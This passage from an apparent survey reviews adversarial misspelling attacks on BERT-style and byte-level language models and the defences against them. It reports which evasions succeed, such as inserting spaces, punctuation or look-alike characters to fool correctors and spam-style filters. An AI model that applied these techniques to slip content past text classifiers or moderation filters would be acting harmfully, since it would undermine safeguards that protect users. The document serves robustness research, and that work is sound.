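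"The movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted misspellings under these rules, and an average film review has about 10⁹⁷, too many to run BERT on them all. But if the spellings of "was" map to two codes, and all spellings of each other word map to a single code, BERT can receive only two different inputs. Running it on both shows whether any of the 431 million misspellings would succeed as an attack.

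For 66% of film reviews, all the permitted misspellings produced the same sequence of codes. The researchers counted the attack as successful for the 0.009% of test examples with more than 10,000 possible sequences. This system's robust accuracies in the table are therefore guaranteed for the permitted misspellings, while those for the other systems are only upper bounds.

| System | Clean, six tasks | Attacked, six tasks | Clean, film reviews | Attacked, film reviews |
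|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | 93.8% | 8.7% |
| BERT with data augmentation | 83.1% | 12.2% | 92.2% | 17.1% |
| Recogniser and BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% | 89.6% | 53.2% |
| Encodings, stability only | 72.7% | 70.0% | 80.6% | 80.1% |
| Encodings, balanced | 76.1% | 71.3% | 83.1% | 80.7% |

The encodings lower accuracy on clean text by about ten points. If all errors matter equally, they are a better choice than plain BERT, based on these averages, only when more than about 13% of texts come from an adversary willing to misspell every word. On the smallest task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the encodings scored 49.8% under attack, which is no better than guessing.

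The encodings did better against an adversary who could only shuffle the middle letters of words. Jones and colleagues built a separate set of groups for this attack, and average accuracy was 81.4% with or without shuffling. Shuffling reduced plain BERT's average accuracy to 15.7%.

### Disguises outside the training data

Both defenses assume that a misspelled word is a few ordinary letters away from the right one. *BERT-Defense* (Keller, Mackensen and Eger, 2021) tested correctors on a wider range of edits from Zeroé, a benchmark that Eger and Benz published in 2020. Its ten types of edit include removing vowels or the spaces between words, spelling words as they sound, and substituting look-alike characters. Zeroé chooses its edits without querying a model, so they are random noise, though much heavier than normal typing errors.

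The researchers altered 400 sentences and measured how closely each corrector restored them. The table shows the average number of character edits between each corrector's output and the original sentence, so lower is better. The examples are versions of "A man is driving a car".

| Disguise | Pyspellchecker | Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser | BERT-Defense | BERT-Defense with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
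| Keyboard typos ("A mwn is dricing a caf") | 2.8 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Missing spaces ("Aman isdriving a car") | 4.5 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Shuffled middle letters ("drnviig") | 9.3 | 7.0 | 9.9 | 2.8 |
| Look-alikes | 8.5 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Phonetic spelling ("izz dreyvinn") | 8.3 | 11.3 | 8.8 | 7.6 |

Pyspellchecker, which uses only edit distance and word frequency, usually did better than the recogniser, even on the keyboard typos the recogniser was trained on. One reason may be a mismatch in vocabulary. In one sentence, the recogniser changed "ix", a typo for "is", to "imax", which suggests it was still biased towards the vocabulary of film reviews. The recogniser also introduced more errors into unaltered sentences than any other corrector in the test.

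#### Combining spelling with context

Keller and colleagues' own system, BERT-Defense, needs no training on misspelled text. It first uses edit distance to find likely words for each string, allowing for missing spaces. It then hides one position at a time and has BERT predict which words would fit there. The two sets of probabilities are multiplied:

P(word | spelling, context) ∝ P(word | spelling) × P(word | context)

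The system goes through the sentence repeatedly, so a better guess at one word can improve the guesses at its neighbours. Until it settles on a word, it gives BERT a blend of the candidates' embeddings. Finally, it uses the original GPT to help choose between versions that divide the text into words differently.

Given "A man ix riding ;n s voat", the system produced "a man is riding in a boat", where the original sentence had "on a boat". Pyspellchecker produced "a man ix riding in s vote" from the same input.

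The version with hints has rules for particular kinds of character edits. For example, it gives a smaller penalty for replacing a character with a look-alike or adding vowels to a word that has none, and it checks whether a string is an anagram of a known word. It restored sentences about as well as 27 crowd workers did, though the workers were better at phonetic spelling and worse at fully shuffled words.

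When BERT-Defense fails, it can produce a fluent sentence with a different meaning, which is harder to notice than a garbled word. It changed "To lorge doog's wronsing in sum grass" to "two large dogs rolling in the grass", although "wronsing" stood for "running". The system also took 8 seconds per sentence, compared with 0.1 for the recogniser. Keller and colleagues didn't test it against an adversary who could search for its mistakes.

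The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes later defenses that also use a language model to clean text. One hides parts of the input and has the model fill them in, which improved accuracy against DeepWordBug and two attacks that replace whole words. The survey also covers DiffuseDef, which removes noise from the classifier's internal vectors and doesn't change the text.

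### What happens when the attacker breaks a rule

Abad Rocamora and colleagues used their black-box attack, Charmer, to test the recogniser and Robust Encodings on film reviews. They began with five rules based on the earlier studies, then dropped one at a time. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Rule dropped | Recogniser | Robust Encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Don't edit the same word twice | 74.09% | 5.46% |
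| Leave words of fewer than four characters alone | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Keep the last character | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| Keep the first character | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Use only lower-case English letters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

The rise from 0.96% to 98.09% comes from letting the attacker use characters other than lower-case English letters, including punctuation and spaces. Spaces are especially damaging because both defenses process text one word at a time. When the attacker replaced the first "a" in "charming" with a space, the recogniser turned "ch rming" into "cold running". Robust Encodings turned "aff ecting" into "adolf eating".

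The recogniser was vulnerable even with all five rules. Its 70.34% looks much worse than its results in the original test partly because Charmer could make up to ten edits instead of one or two, and substitute any letter instead of only neighbouring keys. Without the rules, the recogniser made BERT slightly easier to attack, as Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits to fool BERT behind the recogniser and 1.47 to fool BERT alone.

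#### Were the rules reasonable?

*LipSpell* cites Damerau's 1964 finding that more than 80% of typing errors involve a single insertion, deletion, substitution or swap. One edit per word is therefore a fair approximation of accidental typos. Assuming that the first and last letters stay unchanged is harder to justify, since fingers slip on those keys too, and typists also leave out spaces or add them in the wrong place.

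The rules were too narrow to cover what an adversary can do. Spammers have no reason to limit themselves to lower-case letters, and TextBugger inserted spaces into words in 2018, before either defense appeared.

Jones and colleagues' guarantee covers only the edits they specified, so the results don't invalidate it. The results also don't prove that every corrector would fail, because the defenders had no chance to retrain on the new edits. A character normaliser could remove some of the stray symbols. Inserted spaces are harder to correct. BERT-Defense can separate words that run together, but it has no step for rejoining the halves of a split word, and deleting every space would also join words that should be separate.

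#### Training on the attack instead

Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider adversarial training more promising. They trained BERT on film reviews, using Charmer to make one edit to each review that would fool the model at that stage of training. Charmer's success rate with one edit fell from 64.02% to 20.34%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews also fell, from 92.43% to 87.20%. By these figures, accuracy under attack roughly doubled, from about 33% to 69%.

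Pruthi and colleagues gained only about one point from adversarial training in 2019. The two studies used different attacks and training methods, so it isn't clear which change explains the different results. The new result also doesn't show that adversarial training works better than a corrector, because the trained model was tested on one edit and the correctors on up to ten.

Training against a different kind of attack didn't help against typos. TextGrad replaces whole tokens, which usually produces different words rather than typos. Training on its examples lowered the success rate of TextFooler, another word-replacement attack, from 95.16% to 71.36%. But Charmer's success rate rose by 3.3 points to 67.34%, and clean accuracy dropped to 80.94%. The researchers conclude that this training weakens a model against typos. However, the rise is smaller than the 4.9-point variation between their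 five training runs, so it is safer to conclude that the training gives no protection.

### Where correction still pays

Sperduti and Moreo (2025) report in their survey, *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, that companies still commonly run a corrector first and design the rest of the system for clean text. They argue that this can't be a complete solution, partly because there isn't always one correct form. "Labor" and "labour" are both standard, and a dialect spelling may be deliberate. Correction can also erase evidence about the writer. Someone who types "allñow" for "allow" may be using a Spanish keyboard, which would help to identify who wrote an anonymous text.

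#### Search queries

Spelling correction is useful in search because queries are short and one wrong word can lead to the wrong documents. *QE-RAG* (2025) added typing errors to queries in six datasets for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and gives them to a language model. The errors made the answers worse, but correcting the queries helped, as did training the search component on misspelled queries.

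A corrector can also damage a correctly spelled query. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) gives the example of "agentic", a recent AI term that spelling checkers often flag as a mistake. Song and performer names create the same problem. *Low-Latency Spell Correction for Japanese Music Search Queries* (2026) compared a small purpose-built model with SymSpell and a large language model.

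| Corrector | Misspelled queries it changed | Exact corrections | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 71.98% | 41.09% | 11.62% |
| SymSpell | 84.23% | 22.19% | 25.95% |
| Large language model | 98.79% | 48.27% | 27.24% |

The large model corrected the most queries exactly, but its other answers were often far from the intended text. It also left only 53.45% of correctly spelled queries unchanged, compared with 65.09% for SymSpell. The small model returns the query unchanged when its confidence is low, and it took less than 4 milliseconds, while the large model took about 800. A version of the small model trained on random noise instead of realistic errors did far worse.

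Correction might also suit systems that depend on a few command words. *Textraction* (2026) describes a program that separates sounds according to written instructions such as "keep" or "remove". When every instruction word had a typo, 12.9% of its outputs in one task contained the opposite of the requested sound. The researchers didn't test a corrector, but matching a misspelled command against a short list should be much easier than correcting free text.

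#### Cleaning data and filtering attacks

Sometimes the corrected text is itself the goal. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026) used a language model to correct misspelled answers in a word-association study. The researchers collected human corrections for 1,000 trials, using half to develop the model's instructions and the other half to check the results. They told the model to change as little as possible and to leave names and correctly spelled foreign words alone. The misspellings were not attempts to fool the model, and the researchers could measure its mistakes before using its output.

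Using a language model to clean hostile text is riskier. *ExplainableGuard* (2025) has a model repair suspicious input and explain each change. In the published examples, the model changed "gurl" to "girl" and treated "gaol" as a disguised "goal", although "gaol" is also an old spelling of "jail". It also flagged the word "hate" in a review as an attacker's insertion meant to reverse the sentiment. If a real reviewer had written the word, removing it would have changed the opinion the review expressed.

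#### In front of large language models

Large language models can often interpret misspelled words without help, so a corrector adds less. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a front end that flags suspicious words and replaces each with the most common dictionary word within two edits. Flagging words that the tokenizer had split into unusually many pieces was enough alone to detect typos with an F1 score of 0.70 to 0.75, and combining this with other signs raised the score to between 0.77 and 0.81. The repair step restored 67.0% of the misspelled words.

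*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) studied typos in jamo, the letters that make up Korean syllable blocks. Running a Korean grammar corrector before the model produced little or no reliable improvement on exam questions and sometimes lowered accuracy. Warning the model that the text might contain typos was no better. Having the model reason step by step before answering helped more and also improved accuracy on questions without typos.

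## Models that read characters or bytes, since 2020

A spelling corrector picks one word before the text reaches the model, and the model can't recover if that word is wrong. The second proposed remedy is to have the model read characters directly. BERT receives "bosfon" as three fragments unrelated to Boston, while a character-aware model still gets five of the six correct letters in their usual places.

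HotFlip and the search by Pruthi and colleagues both easily fooled character-level networks, but those networks lacked BERT's broad pretraining. Since 2020, researchers have pretrained several character and byte models and tested them mostly with random noise.

### How the designs build their input

#### CharacterBERT

El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2020), in *CharacterBERT*, wanted a BERT for medical text. BERT's vocabulary splits even a correctly spelled "paracetamol" into "para", "ce", "tam" and "ol". They replaced the table of word pieces with the small convolutional network from ELMo, which builds one vector for each word in four steps:

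1. It converts the word to bytes, up to a limit of 50, and looks up a vector of 16 numbers for each.
2. It slides 2,048 filters along the word. The narrowest cover one character at a time and the widest cover seven.
3. It keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in the word.
4. Two more layers mix these responses, and a final step reduces them to 768 numbers, the size of a BERT embedding.

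A three-character filter passes over "bos", "ost", "sto" and "ton" in "boston", and over "bos", "osf", "sfo" and "fon" in "bosfon". Both spellings contain "bos", so a strong response to it survives the typo. Wider filters include the wrong letter more often, so the typo still changes the word's vector, but not completely.

The rest is the same as BERT. The model still splits text into words first, so a space inserted inside a word produces two vectors.

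#### ByT5

ByT5 (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021) also drops the splitting step. It adapts mT5, the multilingual version of Google's T5, to read raw bytes. It needs very few embeddings because there are only 256 byte values. In the Large size, the vocabulary takes up 42% of mT5's 1.23 billion parameters and 0.06% of ByT5's. Xue and colleagues used the freed parameters to widen the model's layers.

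The researchers also made the encoder, which reads the input, deeper than the decoder, which writes the output. ByT5-Large has 36 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers, while mT5-Large has 24 of each. They suspect that a byte model needs a deep encoder to learn which letter sequences make up words and what those words mean, because it has no embedding table to store this. In a test with smaller versions, using equal numbers of encoder and decoder layers lowered accuracy on a language-inference task from 78.3% to 75.4%, although it added parameters.

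#### CANINE, Charformer and MANTa

Reading every byte is slow, so other designs shorten the sequence before the main model processes it. CANINE, a Google model from 2021, reads Unicode characters. There are too many of these for a convenient embedding table, so CANINE uses several smaller tables, each with its own hash function, a fixed formula that turns a character's number into a position in the table. It then concatenates the vectors from all the tables. Two characters may share an entry in one table but are unlikely to share entries in every table.

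*MANTa* (Godey, Castagné and colleagues, 2022) describes how two Google models process characters. CANINE mixes information between neighbouring positions and then shortens the sequence at a fixed rate. Charformer groups characters at several rates and learns how to combine the results.

Godey and colleagues' own model, MANTa, learns where to put the boundaries. A small network gives each byte a probability p of starting a new block. The expected block number of byte i is the sum of these probabilities so far, and its variance follows from the same numbers:

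μᵢ = p₁ + p₂ + … + pᵢ

σᵢ² = p₁(1 − p₁) + … + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Suppose the first four bytes have probabilities of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 of starting a block. The fourth byte's expected block number is then 2.1, with a variance of 0.27. MANTa spreads the byte over nearby blocks with a bell curve, which puts about 75% of it in block 2, 17% in block 3 and 8% in block 1. Because these shares can change gradually, training can adjust the block boundaries along with the rest of the model. MANTa then builds one vector per block and cuts off the sequence of vectors at a quarter of the input's length in bytes, which forces the model to form blocks of several bytes.

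By the end of training, almost all of MANTa's boundary probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and the model mostly starts new blocks at spaces and punctuation. A wrong letter inside a word should therefore not move the boundaries.

### Typos the models had not seen in training

El Boukkouri and colleagues tested CharacterBERT on MedNLI, a set of sentence pairs drawn from clinical notes. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They misspelled a set share of the test words by making one random character edit in each. CharacterBERT's lead over BERT was less than 1 point on clean text and grew to about 5 points when 40% of the words had typos. When the training data also contained typos, both models handled misspellings better and CharacterBERT still scored higher.

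This comparison is better evidence than the earlier one between BERT and ELMo, because its two models had the same main architecture and the same pretraining text. The gain is modest, though, for text in which two words in five are wrong.

The differences between ByT5-Large and mT5-Large were bigger. Xue and colleagues tried five kinds of noise:

- dropping each character with a probability of 10%
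- repeating 20% of characters one to three extra times
- capitalising everything and padding each character with spaces, as in "A N O W L"
- capitalising everything
- giving each letter a random case

The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost on XNLI, an inference task like MedNLI but in 15 languages. Both models trained only on English examples. Without noise, mT5 scored 81.1% and ByT5 79.7%.

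| Noise | mT5, noise in test only | ByT5, noise in test only | mT5, noise in training too | ByT5, noise in training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped characters | 18.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| Repeated characters | 12.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Spaced capitals | 34.4 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 8.7 |
| All capitals | 8.1 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Random case | 19.2 | 5.9 | 25.7 | 1.5 |

ByT5 lost less than mT5 in every row. The largest gaps involve capitals and spacing, which are weak evidence about typing errors. Dropped characters, the closest to ordinary typos, left ByT5 at 68.3% and mT5 at 62.8%. Training on text with dropped characters narrowed the gap between the two models' losses from 7 points to 2.

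Randomly changing the case of letters hurt mT5 more after the model had trained on text altered this way. Xue and colleagues don't explain this. mT5 may have learned to handle oddly capitalised English fragments, which would not have helped with fragments of other languages.

Reading bytes doesn't restore the information lost when characters are dropped. On a question-answering task with noise in training, the byte-level ByT5 lost only 3.0 points when characters were repeated but 19.5 when they were dropped, compared with 24.0 for the subword-based mT5. The models had to spell the answer correctly, and removing an extra letter is easier than guessing a missing one.

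### A conflicting result from MANTa

Godey and colleagues got a different result when they compared T5, ByT5 and MANTa on film-review sentences. They deleted, replaced or inserted bytes at 5%, 10% or 15% of positions. When only the test data was noisy, the three models did about equally well at each noise level. After training on noisy text, ByT5 and MANTa adapted, but T5's accuracy still fell quickly as the noise increased. These results suggest that reading bytes helps a model learn to handle typos but doesn't protect it without training on noisy text.

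The amount of pretraining may explain much of the conflict. To keep the amount of computation equal, Godey and colleagues trained their own small ByT5 for 200,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences, or 12.8 million sequences. T5 and MANTa were trained on about five times as many, and Google's ByT5 models on about eighty times as many, or a billion. A byte model has to learn from scratch which letters make up words, and the small ByT5 may not have learned enough to recognise altered ones.

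That can't be the whole explanation, because CharacterBERT beat BERT on unseen typos with far less pretraining than Google's ByT5 had. The models in Godey and colleagues' test were also much smaller than ByT5-Large and handled only English, and a review's sentiment can depend on a single word that noise makes unreadable for any model. None of the noise involved capitals. No one has varied these factors one at a time.

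A third study supports the view that a fully pretrained ByT5 has some protection against misspellings even before it is trained on them. In *Bi-Phone*, Gupta, Sai and colleagues (2023) imitated the misspellings of English learners whose first language is Hindi or Bengali, such as "bery" for "very". They misspelled about 30% of the words in one part of each test question and left the training data clean. They tested the Base versions of mT5 and ByT5, which are about half the size of the Large versions.

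On yes-or-no questions about a passage, mT5 lost 9.3 points and ByT5 lost 5.2. On a task of filling in a missing name, they lost 8.8 and 4.6. But ByT5 lost more than mT5 on one inference task, 10.8 points compared with 6.5, and both lost 4.4 on a test of word meanings. All the text was English, so ByT5's advantage doesn't depend on testing in many languages.

Putting a spelling corrector in front of ByT5 mostly lowered accuracy, even though Gupta and colleagues marked the misspelled words for the corrector. Accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell from 74.0% to 72.8%. The corrector often produced a word further from the intended one than the misspelling was. Extra pretraining on the pronunciation of correctly spelled words worked better, raising accuracy on the inference task from 70.4% to 76.2%.

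### Character readers under attack

All the tests so far used random or preset misspellings, but the main objection to character-aware models is that adversaries benefit when every misspelling produces a different input. Researchers have attacked two character-level models by searching for harmful edits.

#### MockingBERT

*MockingBERT* (Jezabek and Singh, 2022) replaces the tokenizer and embedding table of an already trained BERT classifier and leaves the rest unchanged. The replacement is a network that reads characters through three LSTM layers. After each character, it predicts whether a subword token ends there and which embedding BERT would have looked up for that token. Jezabek and Singh trained it on 64,000 sentences, adding typos to the input but keeping BERT's embeddings for the correct spelling as the target. The network thus learns to give BERT roughly the vector for "boston"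 when the input contains "bosfon".

Their attack picks words that are much more common in one class of review than in the other. It tries four edits per word and misspells up to ten of these words, with one edit in each. The table gives accuracy on 500 IMDB reviews.

| System | Clean | Attack without spaces | Attack that adds or removes spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.0% | 60.6% | 58.6% |
| BERT trained on misspelled reviews | 88.4% | 53.6% | 55.4% |
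| Robust Encodings, balanced, and BERT | 78.6% | 72.0% | 53.8% |
| MockingBERT trained on clean text | 86.4% | 56.4% | 53.6% |
| MockingBERT trained on misspelled text | 86.8% | 70.6% | 69.0% |

MockingBERT reads the whole text as one string of characters, so it resisted changes to spaces, which had defeated the word-by-word defenses. It also lost little accuracy on clean reviews. But when trained without misspellings, it did worse than plain BERT. This agrees with Godey and colleagues' finding that access to characters helps little until a model has been trained on typos.

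The protection was weaker on short texts. On film-review sentences with five possible ratings, the attack without spaces cut MockingBERT's accuracy from 51.6% to 10.8%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Robust Encodings kept an accuracy of 34.6%. The attack made at most 40 queries per text, so a more thorough search would probably lower accuracy further.

#### RETVec

Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed *RETVec* at Google as a character reader for uses such as spam filtering. It writes the Unicode number of each character as 24 binary digits and joins the digits of a word's first 16 characters into a list of 384 zeros and ones. A small network then compresses the list to 256 numbers. The researchers trained this network on words from 157 languages, with up to four typos per word, so that a misspelled word would get numbers close to those of the original.

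They trained small BERT-style classifiers on AG's News, changing only how text entered the model, and attacked each with TextBugger, DeepWordBug and the search by Pruthi and colleagues. The table gives the averages. SentencePiece is another subword tokenizer, and fastText builds word vectors from short runs of letters.

| Input | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
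| Whole words | 89.4% | 32.3% | 63.9% |
| SentencePiece | 89.8% | 25.8% | 71.3% |
| Byte-pair encoding | 90.8% | 29.2% | 67.8% |
| fastText | 92.6% | 40.5% | 56.3% |
| RETVec, binary digits only | 93.0% | 50.6% | 45.6% |
| RETVec | 93.7% | 51.7% | 44.8% |

RETVec was clearly the hardest to fool, but the attacks still made nearly half of its correct answers wrong. The typo-trained network added little against these attacks, since the binary digits alone did almost as well, but it helped more against heavy random noise. Deletions were the hardest typos for RETVec, possibly because a missing letter shifts the digits of every later letter, while a substituted letter changes at most 24 of the 384 digits.

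In Google's own test, a spam filter that used RETVec instead of SentencePiece caught 38% of the spam that the old version had missed, with the same rate of false alarms. The test used real spam, so it is good evidence that the method works in practice, although spammers had not yet had a chance to adapt to the new filter.

RETVec works best for classification. A model that generates text has to select its next token from a list, and Bursztein and colleagues had not found a good way to turn RETVec's vectors back into words.

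#### Pretrained byte models

Neither result shows how well ByT5 would withstand an adversary. The classifiers attacked in the RETVec tests had no language pretraining, and MockingBERT passes its vectors to a BERT pretrained on subwords. The tests of ByT5 by Xue, Godey, Gupta and their colleagues all used noise chosen without reference to the model. In 2022, Jezabek and Singh listed training CANINE, Charformer and ByT5 on misspelled text as future work.

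The nearest evidence comes from Chinese. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers* (2020) found that pretrained character-level models were not robust to white-box or black-box attacks. But a Chinese character often carries the meaning of a whole word or much of one, so replacing it is more like replacing an English word than mistyping a letter.

### What it costs

Text is about four times as long in bytes as in mT5's tokens, and ByT5's main model has to process every byte. On XNLI, ByT5 was 6.4 to 9.5 times slower than mT5 at inference, depending on model size. It was 3.7 to 6.4 times slower at summarising news stories and about as fast at converting single words to their pronunciations. Pretraining took about a third longer.

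XNLI is close to the worst case for ByT5's slowdown because the input is two sentences and the output is a single digit. The deep encoder has to process every input byte, and the shallow decoder saves almost no time on such a short output. Spam and toxicity filters also take a long message and return a one-word answer, so the slowdown would be large in the applications where adversarial typos matter most.

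Designs that shorten their input avoid much of the slowdown from reading characters or bytes. MANTa took 2.3 times as long as T5 per training step, while a byte-level T5 of the same size took 8 times as long. CharacterBERT took 55 hours to pretrain, compared with 26.5 for BERT, but it was slightly faster at inference because a long medical term takes up one position in its input instead of several.

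ByT5's advantage over mT5 on noisy text may come partly from its extra computation. Xue and colleagues gave the two models the same number of parameters, but ByT5 uses more computation on each sentence.

### Byte-level language models at matched compute

#### Bytes inside words

Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*, compared models that use the same amount of computation per document. In their design, a small encoder turns the bytes of each word into one vector. A large backbone network processes these word vectors and predicts a vector for the next word. A small decoder then spells that word out byte by byte.

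Their English training text has about 690 words for every 1,000 subword tokens, so the backbone runs less often than a subword model does. This leaves room for a larger backbone. A hierarchical model with a backbone of 9.2 billion parameters needs about as much computation as a subword model with 7.0 billion. Measured speed did not always match the calculation. At the smallest and largest sizes, the two kinds of model took about the same time per training step, but at the middle size the hierarchical model took 2.3 seconds and the subword model 1.6.

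The two kinds of model had similar scores on most of 17 standard tests. To measure robustness, the researchers shuffled, randomised or deleted 10% of the characters in each word of a question, or put the whole question in capitals. The hierarchical model lost less accuracy with every kind of noise and at all three model sizes. With capitals, the subword model lost three times as much accuracy as the hierarchical model. Given the beginning "The quick brwon", the hierarchical model continued with "fox jumps over the lazy dog", and the subword model with "-out of the 1980s".

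Equal computation rules out one explanation for ByT5's advantage, but the hierarchical model still had more parameters. The sizes of the losses are also hard to interpret. The tests were multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. On one of them, MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, even the largest models scored only about 32% on clean text, so neither had much accuracy to lose.

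The model splits text at spaces, so, like CharacterBERT, it is vulnerable to spaces inserted in words. Grouping bytes by a fixed count would avoid this, but one extra letter at the start of a text would then shift all the later group boundaries. Fixed groups also did worse on clean text. The smallest hierarchical model predicted the next byte correctly 82.6% of the time with eight-byte groups and 83.7% of the time when it grouped bytes by word.

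#### Byte Latent Transformer

Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, placed the boundaries according to how predictable the text is. A small language model estimates the probability p(v) of each possible next byte v, and from these the program calculates the entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Two equally likely bytes give an entropy of 1 bit, while two bytes with probabilities of 99% and 1% give about 0.08 bits. In one version, a new group of bytes, or patch, starts wherever the entropy exceeds a set threshold. After "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but after "M" the rest of "Mozart" is easy to predict and can share a patch. The large main network runs once per patch, so it runs more often where the text is less predictable.

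A typo makes the following letters harder to predict, so it may well cause extra patch boundaries. But unlike a subword tokenizer, the model keeps access to the bytes inside each patch. It also adds vectors for the strings of three to eight bytes that end at each position. At the last letter of "boston", these strings include "ton", "ston", "oston" and "boston". The typo "bosfon" changes all four, but it leaves the vectors for "bos" and the five correct letters unchanged.

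Pagnoni and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to 4 trillion bytes. With equal training computation, their model matched the performance of Llama 3, Meta's subword model. It could also run with as little as half the computation if they accepted slightly lower scores. They report that it was more robust to noisy input than models with tokenizers. Neitemeier and colleagues reported a similar result for a different way of grouping bytes. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026) continues work on Pagnoni and colleagues' design.

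## What re-segmentation does to a word's meaning, 2020 to 2026

Character and byte models often withstand random typos better than subword models, but they usually differ in other ways too, so it isn't clear how much of the damage comes from the tokenizer. Kumar and colleagues suggested in 2020 that typos hurt BERT because the tokenizer splits a misspelled word into fragments that mean something else. If so, a misspelled word that keeps some of its usual tokens should keep more of its meaning than one that loses them all, and models with different tokenizers should react differently to the same typo.

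### How easily a model learns to spot a typo

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on tokenizers. They suggested that the alterations a model can most easily learn to detect are also the ones that do it the most harm. They measured how easy an alteration is to detect, which they call its learnability, in three steps:

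1. They gave each text a random label, 0 or 1, so that nothing in the original texts could help a model predict it.
2. They altered a share p of the training texts labelled 1, for example by adding keyboard typos.
3. They trained a model to predict the labels. They then took test texts labelled 1 and subtracted its accuracy on the unaltered versions from its accuracy on the altered ones.

If p is 0.01, only 100 of 10,000 texts labelled 1 contain typos, so the model has few examples linking typos to that label. When p was 1, every model learned the connection almost perfectly. The researchers tried eight values of p and combined the results into one score that weights small values of p heavily. The table shows the scores on IMDB film reviews, averaged over BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and a recurrent network.

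| Alteration | Example | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Digits for letters | "qui3t" for "quiet" | 2.07 |
| Look-alike characters | "ràre" for "rare" | 1.93 |
| Abbreviations | "wuz" for "was" | 1.79 |
| Random capitals | "quiEt" for "quiet" | 1.72 |
| Keyboard typos | "rarw" for "rare" | 1.58 |
| Doubled punctuation | two full stops for one | 1.50 |
| Shuffled words | the whole sentence in random order | 1.42 |
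| Added or missing spaces | "thenand" for "then and" | 1.36 |

Zhang and colleagues measured robustness by training the same models on clean text with the real labels and recording how much accuracy the models lost on altered text. The rank correlation between learnability and robustness was −0.64 on IMDB, −0.82 on Yelp reviews and −0.70 on Quora question pairs. The alterations that models learned to detect most easily therefore tended to reduce accuracy the most. Adding altered texts to the training data also helped most against these alterations.

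This explanation is compatible with tokenization being part of the problem. The researchers think digits and look-alikes were easy to detect because they strongly affect tokenization. But segmentation can't explain all the results. Shuffling words leaves each word's tokens unchanged, yet it was the easiest alteration for BERT to detect in Yelp reviews. The study also doesn't establish that learnability causes poor robustness. An alteration that greatly changes a model's internal vectors could be both easy to detect and harmful, without one causing the other.

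### Missing, kept and added tokens

To study segmentation damage more directly, Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, compared the tokens of single words before and after misspelling. They call their method the CoLeS probe, short for Contrastive Lexical Semantic. If S is the set of tokens in the correct spelling and S′ the set in the misspelling, then

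kept tokens: O = S ∩ S′

missing tokens: M = S − O

added tokens: A = S′ − O

These sets count repeated tokens separately. The kind of damage depends on which of the sets are empty.

| Damage | Example | Missing | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | tasty → taaasty | tasty | none | ta, aa, sty |
| Complete | stun → stunn | s, tun | none | stu, nn |
| Partial | effectiveness → efectiveness | effect | iveness | efe, ect |
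| Additive, inside the word | insubstantial → insuubstantial | none | ins, ub, stan, tial | u |
| Additive, at the end | hilarious → hilariousss | none | hil, ario, us | s, s |
| Missing | insubstantial → insstantial | ub | ins, stan, tial | none |

"Intact" refers to the correct spelling, which is a single whole-word token. The name is confusing because this damage leaves none of the original tokens.

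The researchers took words from a list of positive and negative terms and made one typo in each, either by swapping two inner letters or by hitting a neighbouring key. They also collected drawn-out spellings, such as "amazinggg", from 1.6 million tweets. For BERT, 36% of the typos caused intact damage, 14% complete damage and 49% partial damage. The shares for RoBERTa were 46%, 12% and 42%. Intact and complete damage both leave none of the word's usual tokens, and together they made up about 50% of the typos for BERT and 58% for RoBERTa. Only the drawn-out spellings caused purely additive damage.

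Li and colleagues then ran each spelling through the model on its own, averaged the resulting token vectors, and measured the cosine similarity between the correct and misspelled versions. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Even unrelated words can score well above 0 in these models, so they also compared each correct word with "the" as a baseline.

| Damage | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
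|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Complete | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Partial | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Additive | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Baseline ("the") | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

In all three models, similarity was higher when more of the original tokens remained, as Kumar and colleagues' explanation predicts. On average, BERT's vector for a correctly spelled word was more similar to its vector for "the" than to its vector for the same word with a typo. This comparison probably exaggerates the loss of meaning, because "the" is a single familiar token, like many of the correctly spelled words, while a misspelling is usually several fragments. That difference alone could lower the similarity.

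A second test is easier to interpret. The researchers took words whose sentiment BERT had correctly identified as positive or negative, and checked whether it still did so after a typo. BERT was right for 59% of words with intact damage, 66% with complete damage and 79% with partial damage. Guessing would give about 50%, so BERT recovered little of the sentiment when none of the usual tokens were left. RoBERTa scored 60%, 57% and 74% in the same order, so its lowest score was for complete damage rather than intact damage.

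### Why words with their own token lose the most

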